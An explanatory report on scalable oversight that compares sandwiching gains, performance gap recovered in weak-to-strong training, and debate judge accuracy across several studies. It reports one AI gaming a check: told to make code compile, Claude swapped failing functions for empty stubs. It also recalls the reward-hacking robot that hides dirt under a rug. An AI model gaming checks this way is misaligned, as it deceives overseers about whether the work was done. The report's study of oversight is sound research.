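# Sandwiching gains, performance gap recovered and judge accuracy as measures of progress in scalable oversight

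## Why oversight research needs stand-in measures

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably on tasks where they outperform their supervisors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, focused on the fact that a person cannot grade everything a system does during training, so the system has to learn from signals that take less human effort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) focused instead on how people can accurately supervise training on tasks too complex for them to understand and verify.

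Researchers report progress on this problem with three numbers: the accuracy that non-experts gain from an AI assistant, the share of a performance gap that a strong model recovers when it learns from a weaker model's labels, and the accuracy of judges who read debates between AI systems. All three come from experiments on tasks that somebody can already grade, although the research is meant for tasks that nobody can.

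### Training on human judgement

Developers steer language-model assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the assistant's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the assistant towards outputs with high predicted ratings. The OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls RLHF very effective as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad.

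"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives the example of a model that writes a million-line program. People could not reliably tell whether the program follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Someone who reviewed 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and would forget the first files long before reaching the last.

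*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real case of what was a thought experiment in 2023. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and in May 2026 Sumner had Anthropic's Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust. In 11 days, Claude added more than a million lines, at a peak rate of about 1,300 a minute. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own model.) Sumner asks how anyone reviews a change of that size. He used a test suite with a million assertions and separate copies of Claude told to assume that the code was wrong, and he read some of the output himself.

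Bun had a big advantage here because a working version of the program and tests for it already existed, whereas a new million-line program has neither.

Even so, at one stage Claude was told to make every part of the code compile, which means passing the checks needed to turn source code into a runnable program. It replaced functions that failed the checks with empty stubs, which compile but do nothing. Sumner noticed and tightened the instructions to the reviewers. If a training process had rewarded successful compilation and nobody had looked further, the model would have learned to write stubs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a similar case, in which a cleaning robot's reward depends on whether a person sees dirt, so the robot earns as much by hiding the mess under the rug as by cleaning it up.

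More reviewing hours would help with some of this. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) separates the cost of frequent human evaluation from the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated, and more money solves only the first problem. People can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Handing the job to another AI system, as Sumner did, saves money, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that cheap AI judges are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

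### The missing answer key

Suppose someone invents a better way to review a million-line program. Nobody can test it directly by counting the errors it misses, because that would require a reviewer who finds every error. If such a reviewer existed, the new method would be unnecessary.

Scoring an experiment requires ground truth, meaning the answers that researchers treat as correct. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that there will be none for tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate. Easier tasks have plenty of ground truth, but there is little need for the new method on them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, make the same complaint about present-day systems in general, which differ so much from the future systems of interest that oversight techniques are often both unnecessary and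 cumbersome.

Researchers use a proxy task, which has known answers and stands in for a task whose answers nobody can check. A proxy for checking a program might be a set of short code changes in which engineers have planted flaws. A supervisor who knew where the flaws were would make the experiment pointless, so researchers pick one who is weaker than the model at this task, such as a person who cannot program or a much smaller model. People who know the answers take no part until the scoring.

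In this arrangement, as in the real situation, the supervisor has access to a capable system that may be wrong or misleading and has no direct way to check it. But here, someone finds out afterwards how well the supervisor did.

### Floor, assisted result, ceiling

In a hypothetical experiment of this kind, researchers take 200 changes to a large program and plant a security flaw in half of them. Non-programmers then say whether each change has a flaw.

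- Working alone, they get 55% right, a little better than tossing a coin.
- With an AI assistant that explains the code, they get 70% right.
- Experienced security engineers get 90% right.

The 55% is the floor, or baseline, and the 90% is the ceiling, the performance that counts as full success. The assisted result lies between them. Researchers commonly report it either as the gain over the floor, here 15 percentage points, or as the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that it closes, here 15 points out of 35, or 43%.

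Both figures depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the oversight method. If the assistant's own verdicts, with no person involved, are right 68% of the time, the people added only 2 points to that baseline, and most of the original 15 came from deferring to a decent assistant. If the engineers were tired and managed only 80%, the share would rise from 43% to 60%, although the non-programmers did nothing differently. A reader who sees "60% of the gap" in an abstract should check the accuracies at both ends of the gap before judging the result.

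### Where the three measures came from

Of the three measures, judge accuracy goes back the furthest. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, who names as winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a champion's move but can watch two champions play the game out and count the score. With the large program, one system might claim that the code never sends passwords off the machine, and its opponent might name a function that does. The judge then reads only that function, and perhaps a reply about it, out of the million lines. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter for any particular setting.

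Irving and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. A judge limited to computations of reasonable length (polynomial time) that can only check answers can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once someone supplies them. If the same judge watches a debate in which both sides play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They stress that this is an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms. In their one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

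Sandwiching comes from a blog post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, observed that the language model GPT-3 seemed to know enough medicine to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, yet did not reliably give it. She suggested placing a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and helping the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. In her coding example, expert engineers first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to match that performance by some other process.

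Cotra also wanted researchers to argue or show that the human effort would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger. A commenter predicted that the usual failure would be output "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for, and that experts and their data should stay out of training completely. Experts are needed for scoring, where they can catch what the non-experts missed. The proposal was still untested when Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version on multiple-choice questions in 2022.

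The 2023 OpenAI paper introduced performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues note that their setup resembles sandwiching, but they replaced the human supervisor with a small model. This teacher labels a set of examples, a larger student model trains on those labels, and the researchers check whether the student ends up better than its teacher. The student might instead copy the teacher's mistakes. The researchers hope that a model able to write complicated code already has some internal knowledge of whether the code does what the user asked, so that weak labels only have to bring out that knowledge, which is called elicitation. PGR is 0 when the student does no better than its teacher and 1 when it equals a strong model trained on ground truth. The experiment is quick to run because it works with any pair of models on any task with labels, and no one has to recruit participants.

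All three measures use the same three kinds of result but take them from different sources. "Assisted" only loosely describes the middle result in the performance gap recovered (PGR) row, which is the student's.

| Measure | Floor | Assisted result | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching gain | Non-experts alone, or the model alone | Non-experts working with the model | Experts |
| Performance gap recovered | Weak supervisor | Strong student trained on the weak supervisor's labels | Strong model trained on ground truth |
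| Judge accuracy | Judge without the debate | Judge after the debate | All answers correct, unless the study sets a lower ceiling |

### Milestones, and three questions to ask of them

A score is more useful when researchers commit to it beforehand. A milestone is a result stated in advance that would count as progress, together with the test for whether anyone has reached it. In the invented experiment, the milestone might be that by December, non-programmers with an assistant will correctly classify 80% of changes that the assistant's developers have never seen.

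Software companies set targets like this all the time, and He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one of them closely. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The metric was merged pull requests per engineer per month, a pull request being a proposed change to the code. The company got there in the tenth month. Meanwhile the share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviews in which a person actually wrote a comment fell from roughly 39% of changes to 21%. The target metric registered none of this. (Nor did the rate at which engineers reversed changes, which stayed flat, so the thinner review may have done little harm. It is hard to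 know.)

The study is about productivity, but He and colleagues are careful about what their figures support, and the same care applies to oversight scores.

A reported number may be inaccurate. One estimate of how much adopting AI raised an engineer's output ranges from about 14% to about 42%, depending on the statistical method. An oversight score can be wrong because of a faulty answer key, a small sample, an unfairly low baseline, or a supervisor who learned the answers.

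A result may not hold on other tasks. Within one company using the same tools, the increase was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Similarly, a method that helps people with exam questions may help them much less when they review code, and only a test on code can show whether it does.

Even an accurate and widely replicated score may not apply to superhuman systems. He and colleagues found good evidence that engineers were not gaming the count of their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The count was accurate enough, but they add that their checks do not show the value of the extra code. Oversight research has a similar gap between the proxy task and the task that nobody can grade. Bowman and colleagues describe the goal as supervision that is right on the first attempt, across many tasks and with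 increasingly capable models, without experts to correct it afterwards. Experiments with planted flaws can build some confidence in that, but engineers can only plant flaws that they know how to recognise, and a program written by a system better than all of them may contain other kinds.

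## Accuracy gains of assisted non-experts

Besides coding, Cotra suggested a sandwiching experiment on translation between English and French. Researchers first train a model with feedback from people fluent in both languages. Then people who speak only one, perhaps with a dictionary, try to produce an equally good translator by some other process.

Bowman and colleagues describe the design as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. Experts examine the result only after the non-experts have finished, and compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any method of that kind is good enough for the task and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely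 to be.

The sandwiching gain is a simple difference in accuracy and is much more limited than that verdict. It comes from the simplified version of the design that Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022.

### What the 2022 version left out

Bowman and colleagues made two changes, which they call relaxations. Their participants could chat with a fixed model but could not train it or look inside it. The researchers argue that success under this limit is nearly as good as success in the full design, because the answers people extract could later serve as training data.

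They also used labels in place of expert review, counting correct answers to multiple-choice questions that came with an answer key. This is far cheaper, but it changes the ceiling. In Cotra's design, the ceiling is the best that experts can get out of the same model. With an answer key, researchers can only compare the assisted non-experts with experts' own scores on the questions, and an expert's score is little evidence of what that expert could have made the model do.

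### The experiment

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. Participants used it on two sets of questions:

- MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams.
- QuALITY tests reading comprehension on passages of about 5,000 words. These ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find things.

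Five people hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The researchers kept the results of four of the five.

The model also answered questions with no person involved. In the simplest condition, it got only the question. For MMLU, another condition put five solved examples before the question. In the most elaborate condition, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model chose the version that people would probably rate highest, and the first model based its answer on that version.

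In the results below, calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the confidence assigned to the answers and how often they were right. A vote combines all four participants' answers and gives more weight to those with higher confidence.

| Condition | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
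| Unaided people, vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model, bare question | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model, five examples | 61.9% | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 reasonings | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| Assisted person | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Assisted people, vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant on plain facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between so that the assistant would not make its later answers consistent with an earlier mistake. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then searched the story to check whether they were real.

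### The gain depends on the floor

Assisted people outperformed both unaided people and every version of the model alone on both tasks. The size of the gain depends on which of these is the baseline.

| Floor | MMLU gain (points) | Share of distance to 90.0% | QuALITY gain (points) | Share of distance to 93.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 18.2 | 0.55 | 28.2 | 0.63 |
| Model, bare question | 18.2 | 0.55 | 17.6 | 0.51 |
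| Model, five examples | 13.5 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 reasonings | 9.8 | 0.40 | 9.9 | 0.37 |

On MMLU, assisted people scored 75.4, compared with 57.2 for unaided people. That is a gain of 18.2 points out of the 32.8 that separate unaided people from the expert estimate. Measured from the best model-only score, the gain is 9.8 points out of 24.4. QuALITY looks much better than MMLU when gains are measured from the unaided score, but no better when they are measured from the best model's score. The large QuALITY gain mostly reflects how badly unaided people do when they have five minutes for a 20-minute read. The researchers chose that limit, and a stricter one would probably have made the gain look larger.

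Bowman and colleagues say in their introduction that assisted people beat the model by about 10 points and their own unaided performance by "up to 36 points". The 10-point figure is for individuals, while the 36-point figure comes from the votes on QuALITY, where four assisted people together scored 86.0% and four unaided people together scored 50.0%. The gain for one person was 28.2 points. On MMLU, voting reduces the gain from 18.2 points to 12.0, because unaided people already do much better when they pool their answers. Four unaided people together scored 66.0% on MMLU, about the same as the best version of the model (65.6%), so the model outperformed unaided non-experts there only when they answered individually.

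### Weak points in the result

Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each group because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack something the model has. The excluded MMLU participant scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. In the QuALITY group, the corresponding scores were 89% and 49%. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but after interacting with the two participants, they thought it more likely that one was very good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

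That is a fair reason, and they acknowledge the selection effect. Still, both excluded people did better alone than the remaining four did with the assistant, even when the four pooled their answers. If these two had gained nothing from assistance, including them would reduce the average gain over unaided people from 18.2 to 14.6 points on MMLU and from 28.2 to 22.6 on QuALITY.

The samples are also small. If each question counts as an independent trial, the 12-point gain between the two MMLU votes has a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so it could be due to chance, but the 36-point gain on QuALITY is too large for chance to explain.

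The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question so that participants could learn which strategies worked. This seems to have had little direct effect on scores, since accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Everyone also did the assisted questions first, so practice would have raised the unaided scores. But in the full design, non-experts have to judge for themselves when their method is reliable enough to stop, and participants who see the correct answer after every question don't have to make that judgment.

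They probably would not have judged it well. With the assistant, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, and calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. The combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but 81% of those answers were right, which leaves about 16 wrong.

One conversation shows how this can happen. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant used a method that had worked before, putting the options to the assistant as true-or-false questions in fresh conversations. The assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership and named democratic leaders as the most productive, then rejected authoritarian leadership too. The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian, and someone who didn't know the experiment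 could not have learned that from the assistant.

The ceilings are also imperfect measures of expert accuracy. The 90% for MMLU is a guess by the benchmark's creators at what a committee of experts would score. With that ceiling, the assisted person covered 0.55 of the distance from the unaided floor, but the fraction would be 0.65 if the true figure were 85% and 0.48 if it were 95%. The 93.5% for QuALITY was measured, but on ordinary readers with no time limit rather than on experts.

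Bowman and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it shows that researchers can run such tests on existing datasets. They do not claim that chatting with a model will be enough to supervise more capable systems.

### Two heads with different knowledge

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest that the gain on MMLU may have come from a very simple strategy, in which people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went with the model. They reanalysed the original data and found that assisted participants were significantly less likely to be right on MMLU questions when their conversation went beyond one turn. The same pattern appeared in a replication.

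A made-up example shows how much this strategy can raise accuracy. A person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, scoring 40 plus 15, or 55%. A model gets 60% right, with its mistakes spread evenly across the questions. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, they score 40 plus 36, or 76%. This is very close to the 2022 result, even though the person cannot spot any of the model's errors on questions they don't already know.

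If the model instead gets 95% right, the same strategy yields 40 plus 57, or 97%, and the gain over the model shrinks from 16 points to 2. If the model also correctly answers every question the person knows, the gain is zero.

The reanalysis does not prove that this happened. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and that alone could produce a correlation between long conversations and wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues also say that their explanation does not cover QuALITY, where people and the model may have contributed different skills. But a gain over both floors is clearly possible without any real oversight, and we cannot tell from the 2022 scores whether there was any.

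### Assisted people on harder questions

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people would know little about. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with an OpenAI model. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of every four.

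Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time with the model. Compared only with their unaided accuracy, that is a gain of 16 points. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting its answer. The 4-point shortfall was statistically significant.

The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model simply switched to the correct answer during the chat, and another 12 were due to things like luck or slips. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by probing it. Those 40 cases are real oversight, but they cover only about a fifth of the model's errors. The overall accuracy also implies that participants did not reach the right answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where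 the model's direct answer was correct.

This can be put as a formula. Let *m* be the model's accuracy alone, *r* the share of its wrong answers that people put right, and *d* the share of its right answers that people spoil. Then:

assisted accuracy − model accuracy = (1 − *m*) × *r* − *m* × *d*

Here *m* is 0.75, *r* is 72/192 or 0.375, and *d* is about 0.18. The result is 0.09 minus 0.13, or about −0.04.

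People improve on the model's accuracy only if *r* is more than *m*/(1 − *m*) times *d*. That factor is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. People who wrongly change one in fifty of the more accurate model's correct answers have to fix 38% of its errors to break even.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They reached 73% accuracy, against 69% for the other half, and did better in the cases where the model was wrong. But the researchers found no significant overall advantage from the arguments.

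The second study by Recchia and colleagues addressed the concern that seven minutes per question without internet access may have been too little for people to do well. They hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and half also got a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4. The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. After their research, both groups had become more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

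A comparison group of ten people used web search and saw no AI output. They also scored 73%, and the best two scored higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to conclude much, but the result suggests that "unaided" accuracy depends on whether people can search the web, since people with neither AI nor internet had scored 55% on similar topics. If the alternative to an AI assistant is a search engine, the gain in this study was about one point.

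Newer models have not made it easier for people to improve on the model's own accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception, and compared more than 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The study offered people help only on the questions where the model was least confident, which is where people ought to be most useful. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. On a test of 122 questions, that lead is less than one question.

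Most of the improvement came from people accepting the model's correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Another method, in which the model split a question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure of, raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY. It had no effect on any of the three deception datasets, which is discouraging because spotting deception will be one of overseers' main tasks.

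The main results of these experiments, with the strongest model-only condition as "AI alone", are as follows.

| Task | Unaided | AI alone | Assisted | Gain over unaided | Gain over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2022 | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | +18.2 | +9.8 |
| QuALITY in five minutes, 2022 | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | +28.2 | +9.9 |
| Law, medicine and Lojban by chat, 2025 | 55% | 75% | 71% | +16 | −4 |
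| Law, surgery and Lojban with web search, 2025 | 73% | 75% | 74% | +1 | −1 |
| Questions on which GPT-5-mini is least confident, 2026 | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | +9.9 | +0.6 |

Studies outside oversight research have mostly found similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person usually lowered accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites the same meta-analysis to explain why it is hard to get assisted human raters to outperform AI raters.

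Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, had people judge whether tutors had praised pupils correctly. People with AI advice were more accurate than people without it but less accurate than the AI alone. Those with no tutoring experience followed the advice more consistently, which raised their accuracy, while experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions. So people who know less and defer more can score better on this measure. This is awkward for a measure of oversight, because someone who always defers gets the model's score and catches none of its mistakes.

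*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is an exception to this pattern. In that study, people checked legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement, but reviewers with the assistant generally did better than either and caught most of its mistakes. Perhaps this task is more like QuALITY, where participants could look up a quotation in the story, than like Lojban grammar, where they had little to check an answer against.

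The sandwiching gain is still useful, but the unaided score alone is not a sufficient baseline. A study should report the gain over the unaided person or the best model-only score, whichever is higher, and report *r* and *d* separately. Separate reporting matters because a protocol that only lowers *d* has taught people to agree with the model, while one that raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 is progress in oversight even if mistaken overrides cancel out the gain in total accuracy.

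### When the model passes the experts

Sandwiching stops working once a model overtakes the experts.

The share of the gap recovered becomes misleading when the model alone outscores the experts. Suppose that experts score 90% and the model alone scores 92%, so the distance from the model floor to the expert ceiling is minus 2 points. An assisted group that scores 91% has covered minus 1 of those minus 2 points, a share of +0.5, while a group that scores 93% gets −0.5. The group that lowered the model's accuracy therefore gets the higher share. The gain in points still works, but only as long as the answer key is more reliable than the model. Experts who review the results can no longer tell whether a disagreement is the model's mistake or their own.

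Xu and colleagues dropped SimpleQA Verified, a dataset of short factual questions, from their experiments on combining human and AI answers because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of the questions correctly, which left too little room for improvement. In Hidden Agenda, one of the deception datasets, the majority answer of unaided people was right 83.3% of the time and the model's answer 81.7%, so the non-experts were already at least as accurate as the model.

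On QuALITY, current models may still fall somewhat short of untimed readers, who scored 93.5%. GPT-5-mini scored 80.6% on a particularly hard subset of the questions, where the majority answer of unaided people scored 61.1%. The 2022 assistant scored at best 66.9% on the ordinary questions. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so stronger current models have probably moved closer to the untimed readers. On MMLU, the 2022 assistant scored 24 points below the expert estimate, and it would be surprising if today's best models left a gap close to that size. Xu and colleagues did not include MMLU in their nine datasets. For exam-style questions they used harder sets such as GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5-mini scored 68.2% and the human majority 44.3%.

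Researchers can keep switching to harder tasks for as long as some experts remain ahead of the model. For when none do, Cotra suggested options such as comparing assisted laypeople with assisted experts, or scoring predictions once the outcome is known. She also argued that if the same tools work across many tasks and levels of skill, there is no particular reason for them to stop working just as a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. She seems right about that transition, but the required ratio of *r* to *d* rises steadily both before and after it, so a method with a comfortable margin at 75% may have none at 95%.

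### A model in the non-expert's place

These experiments are slow. Recruiting and training participants usually takes several weeks, each question can take one person tens of minutes, and researchers have to repeat everything whenever they change the method. Bowman suggested a shortcut he called artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker language model takes the place of the non-expert, so that testing a new protocol takes a few hours. Researchers also have more tasks to choose from, since they can use any task that some deliberately limited model fails to do alone.

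In one of his examples, a model that can hold only a short text in memory has to answer questions about a long document by cross-examining another model that can read all of it. The limited model is warned beforehand that the other model's answers are not always trustworthy. In another example, a small model judges a debate between two larger ones.

Bowman pointed out that a small and a large version of the same assistant differ in ability but may not differ in their goals. If the large one is more capable and equally well-meaning, the small one's best strategy is to ask for the answer and copy it, which involves no oversight. Researchers therefore have to introduce a conflict of goals themselves, as debate does by assigning one side the wrong answer.

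A commenter proposed testing this with chess programs. A weak program would get advice from a strong one that recommends a subtly losing move with some fixed probability. By varying that probability, researchers could measure how much sabotage the weak program can tolerate and still improve. The freelancers grew more confident after 20 minutes of reading, which a weak chess program has no tendency to do, so a protocol that succeeds with the program would still need a trial with people.

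## Performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training

In artificial sandwiching, a weaker model can question a stronger one before answering. In weak-to-strong training, the weak supervisor only provides labels for training the strong student. If the student outperforms its supervisor, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it with performance gap recovered (PGR).

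### The three training runs

Burns and colleagues started with models that had been pretrained on a large amount of text but not trained on the task at hand. They then finetuned these models, or trained them further, on labelled examples. For the language tasks, they split each dataset's training examples in half and kept a separate test set for scoring.

1. A small model trains on the first half with ground-truth labels and becomes the weak supervisor. Call its test accuracy *W*.
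2. The weak supervisor labels the second half, and a large model, the strong student, trains on those labels. Its accuracy is *S*.
3. A fresh copy of the large model trains on ground-truth labels. Its accuracy, *C*, is the ceiling.

On the language tasks, the supervisor's labels are probabilities, for example a 70% chance that a proposed answer is correct. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), follows the same three steps.

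The ceiling lies *C* − *W* above the supervisor, and the student has covered *S* − *W* of that distance. PGR is the share covered:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5.

### Below 0 and above 1

A student that copied every label, including the wrong ones, would have a PGR of 0. A PGR of 1 means that the student performs as well after training on the faulty labels as it would have after training on correct ones.

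PGR can fall outside that range. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solve maths problems and trained a 70-billion-parameter one on its solutions. In one run they kept only the problems on which the small model gave the same answer in all ten attempts, which leaves few hard problems to learn from. The student scored 22.6% on the MATH benchmark, below its supervisor's 23.8%. The ceiling was 33.2%, so the PGR was −0.13.

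A value above 1 means that the student scored higher than the ceiling. This can happen because the ceiling is the result of only one training run, and a different run of the same model can do better. Burns and colleagues informally describe the ceiling as everything the strong model knows, which would make a value above 1 seem impossible.

When the supervisor outscores the ceiling, worse students get higher PGR values. The sandwiching share has the same problem when the model outscores the experts. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls PGR invalid in such cases and leaves its cells blank for one model pair on two of the four benchmarks.

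### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. They tried three kinds of task:

- The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned them all into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%.
- In the chess puzzles, the model had to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000.
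- For reward modelling, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using OpenAI's own ChatGPT data. RLHF relies on a model of this kind, so this is the task closest to how developers actually steer assistants.

| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | As the student gets larger | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | Confidence loss |
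| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | Falls | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement | Extra training on the conversations |

Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, which is surprising given that the training only ever rewarded them for agreeing. (The pretraining text probably contained questions like these, which may have made the knowledge easier to bring out.)

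On language tasks, the confidence loss raised the share of the gap recovered by about 30 or 55 percentage points, depending on the baseline. Burns and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4, finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovers about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. Their detailed results instead compare the 80% with about 25%, the median across datasets for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The "half" probably covers a wider range of supervisors.

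On chess, plain finetuning worked when supervisor and student were close in size, so the researchers replaced one large step in model size with three small ones, a method they call bootstrapping. They finetuned a slightly larger model on the weak model's labels, used that model to label new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students, but in early trials it helped only slightly on language and not at all on reward modelling.

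The weak results on reward modelling are the most worrying, because reward models are used to align language models. Burns and colleagues raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, with the human preferences removed. This step also improves a model trained on ground truth, so they included it in the ceiling run to avoid overstating the method's benefit.

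No method worked consistently across all three kinds of task, and many standard techniques for coping with noisy labels helped little or not at all. The researchers present the successes as proofs of concept and do not recommend using them in practice. They conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

### How the confidence loss works

Plain finetuning penalises the student for disagreeing with its supervisor, even when the student is right. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes during the first pass through the data.

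The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second penalty, for disagreeing with itself. At each step the student's current probability for an example is rounded to 0 or 1, and the student is trained towards a blend of that rounded answer and the weak label:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

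Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being correct, and the student gives it 0.8. Plain finetuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the student's 0.8 is rounded up to 1, and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training slightly raises the student's probability.

At that weight, the weak label can never override the student's rounded answer on a single example. If that answer is 1, the target is at least 0.75 whatever the weak label is, and if it is 0, the target is at most 0.25. The weak labels matter mostly early in training, while α is small, because they show the student what the task is. After that, the method assumes that the student is right more often than its supervisor when they disagree. That assumption is good for a very capable student but poor for one barely better than its supervisor, and the confidence loss did slightly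 worse than plain finetuning with the smaller students.

As a further safeguard, the cut-off for rounding moves from 0.5 as needed so that exactly half of each batch rounds up to 1. This builds in the fact that half of the answers in these datasets are correct. The moving cut-off usually made little difference, though it mattered a lot in a few settings. Burns and colleagues say that it is practical only for tasks with a small number of possible answers, which excludes tasks such as writing a program.

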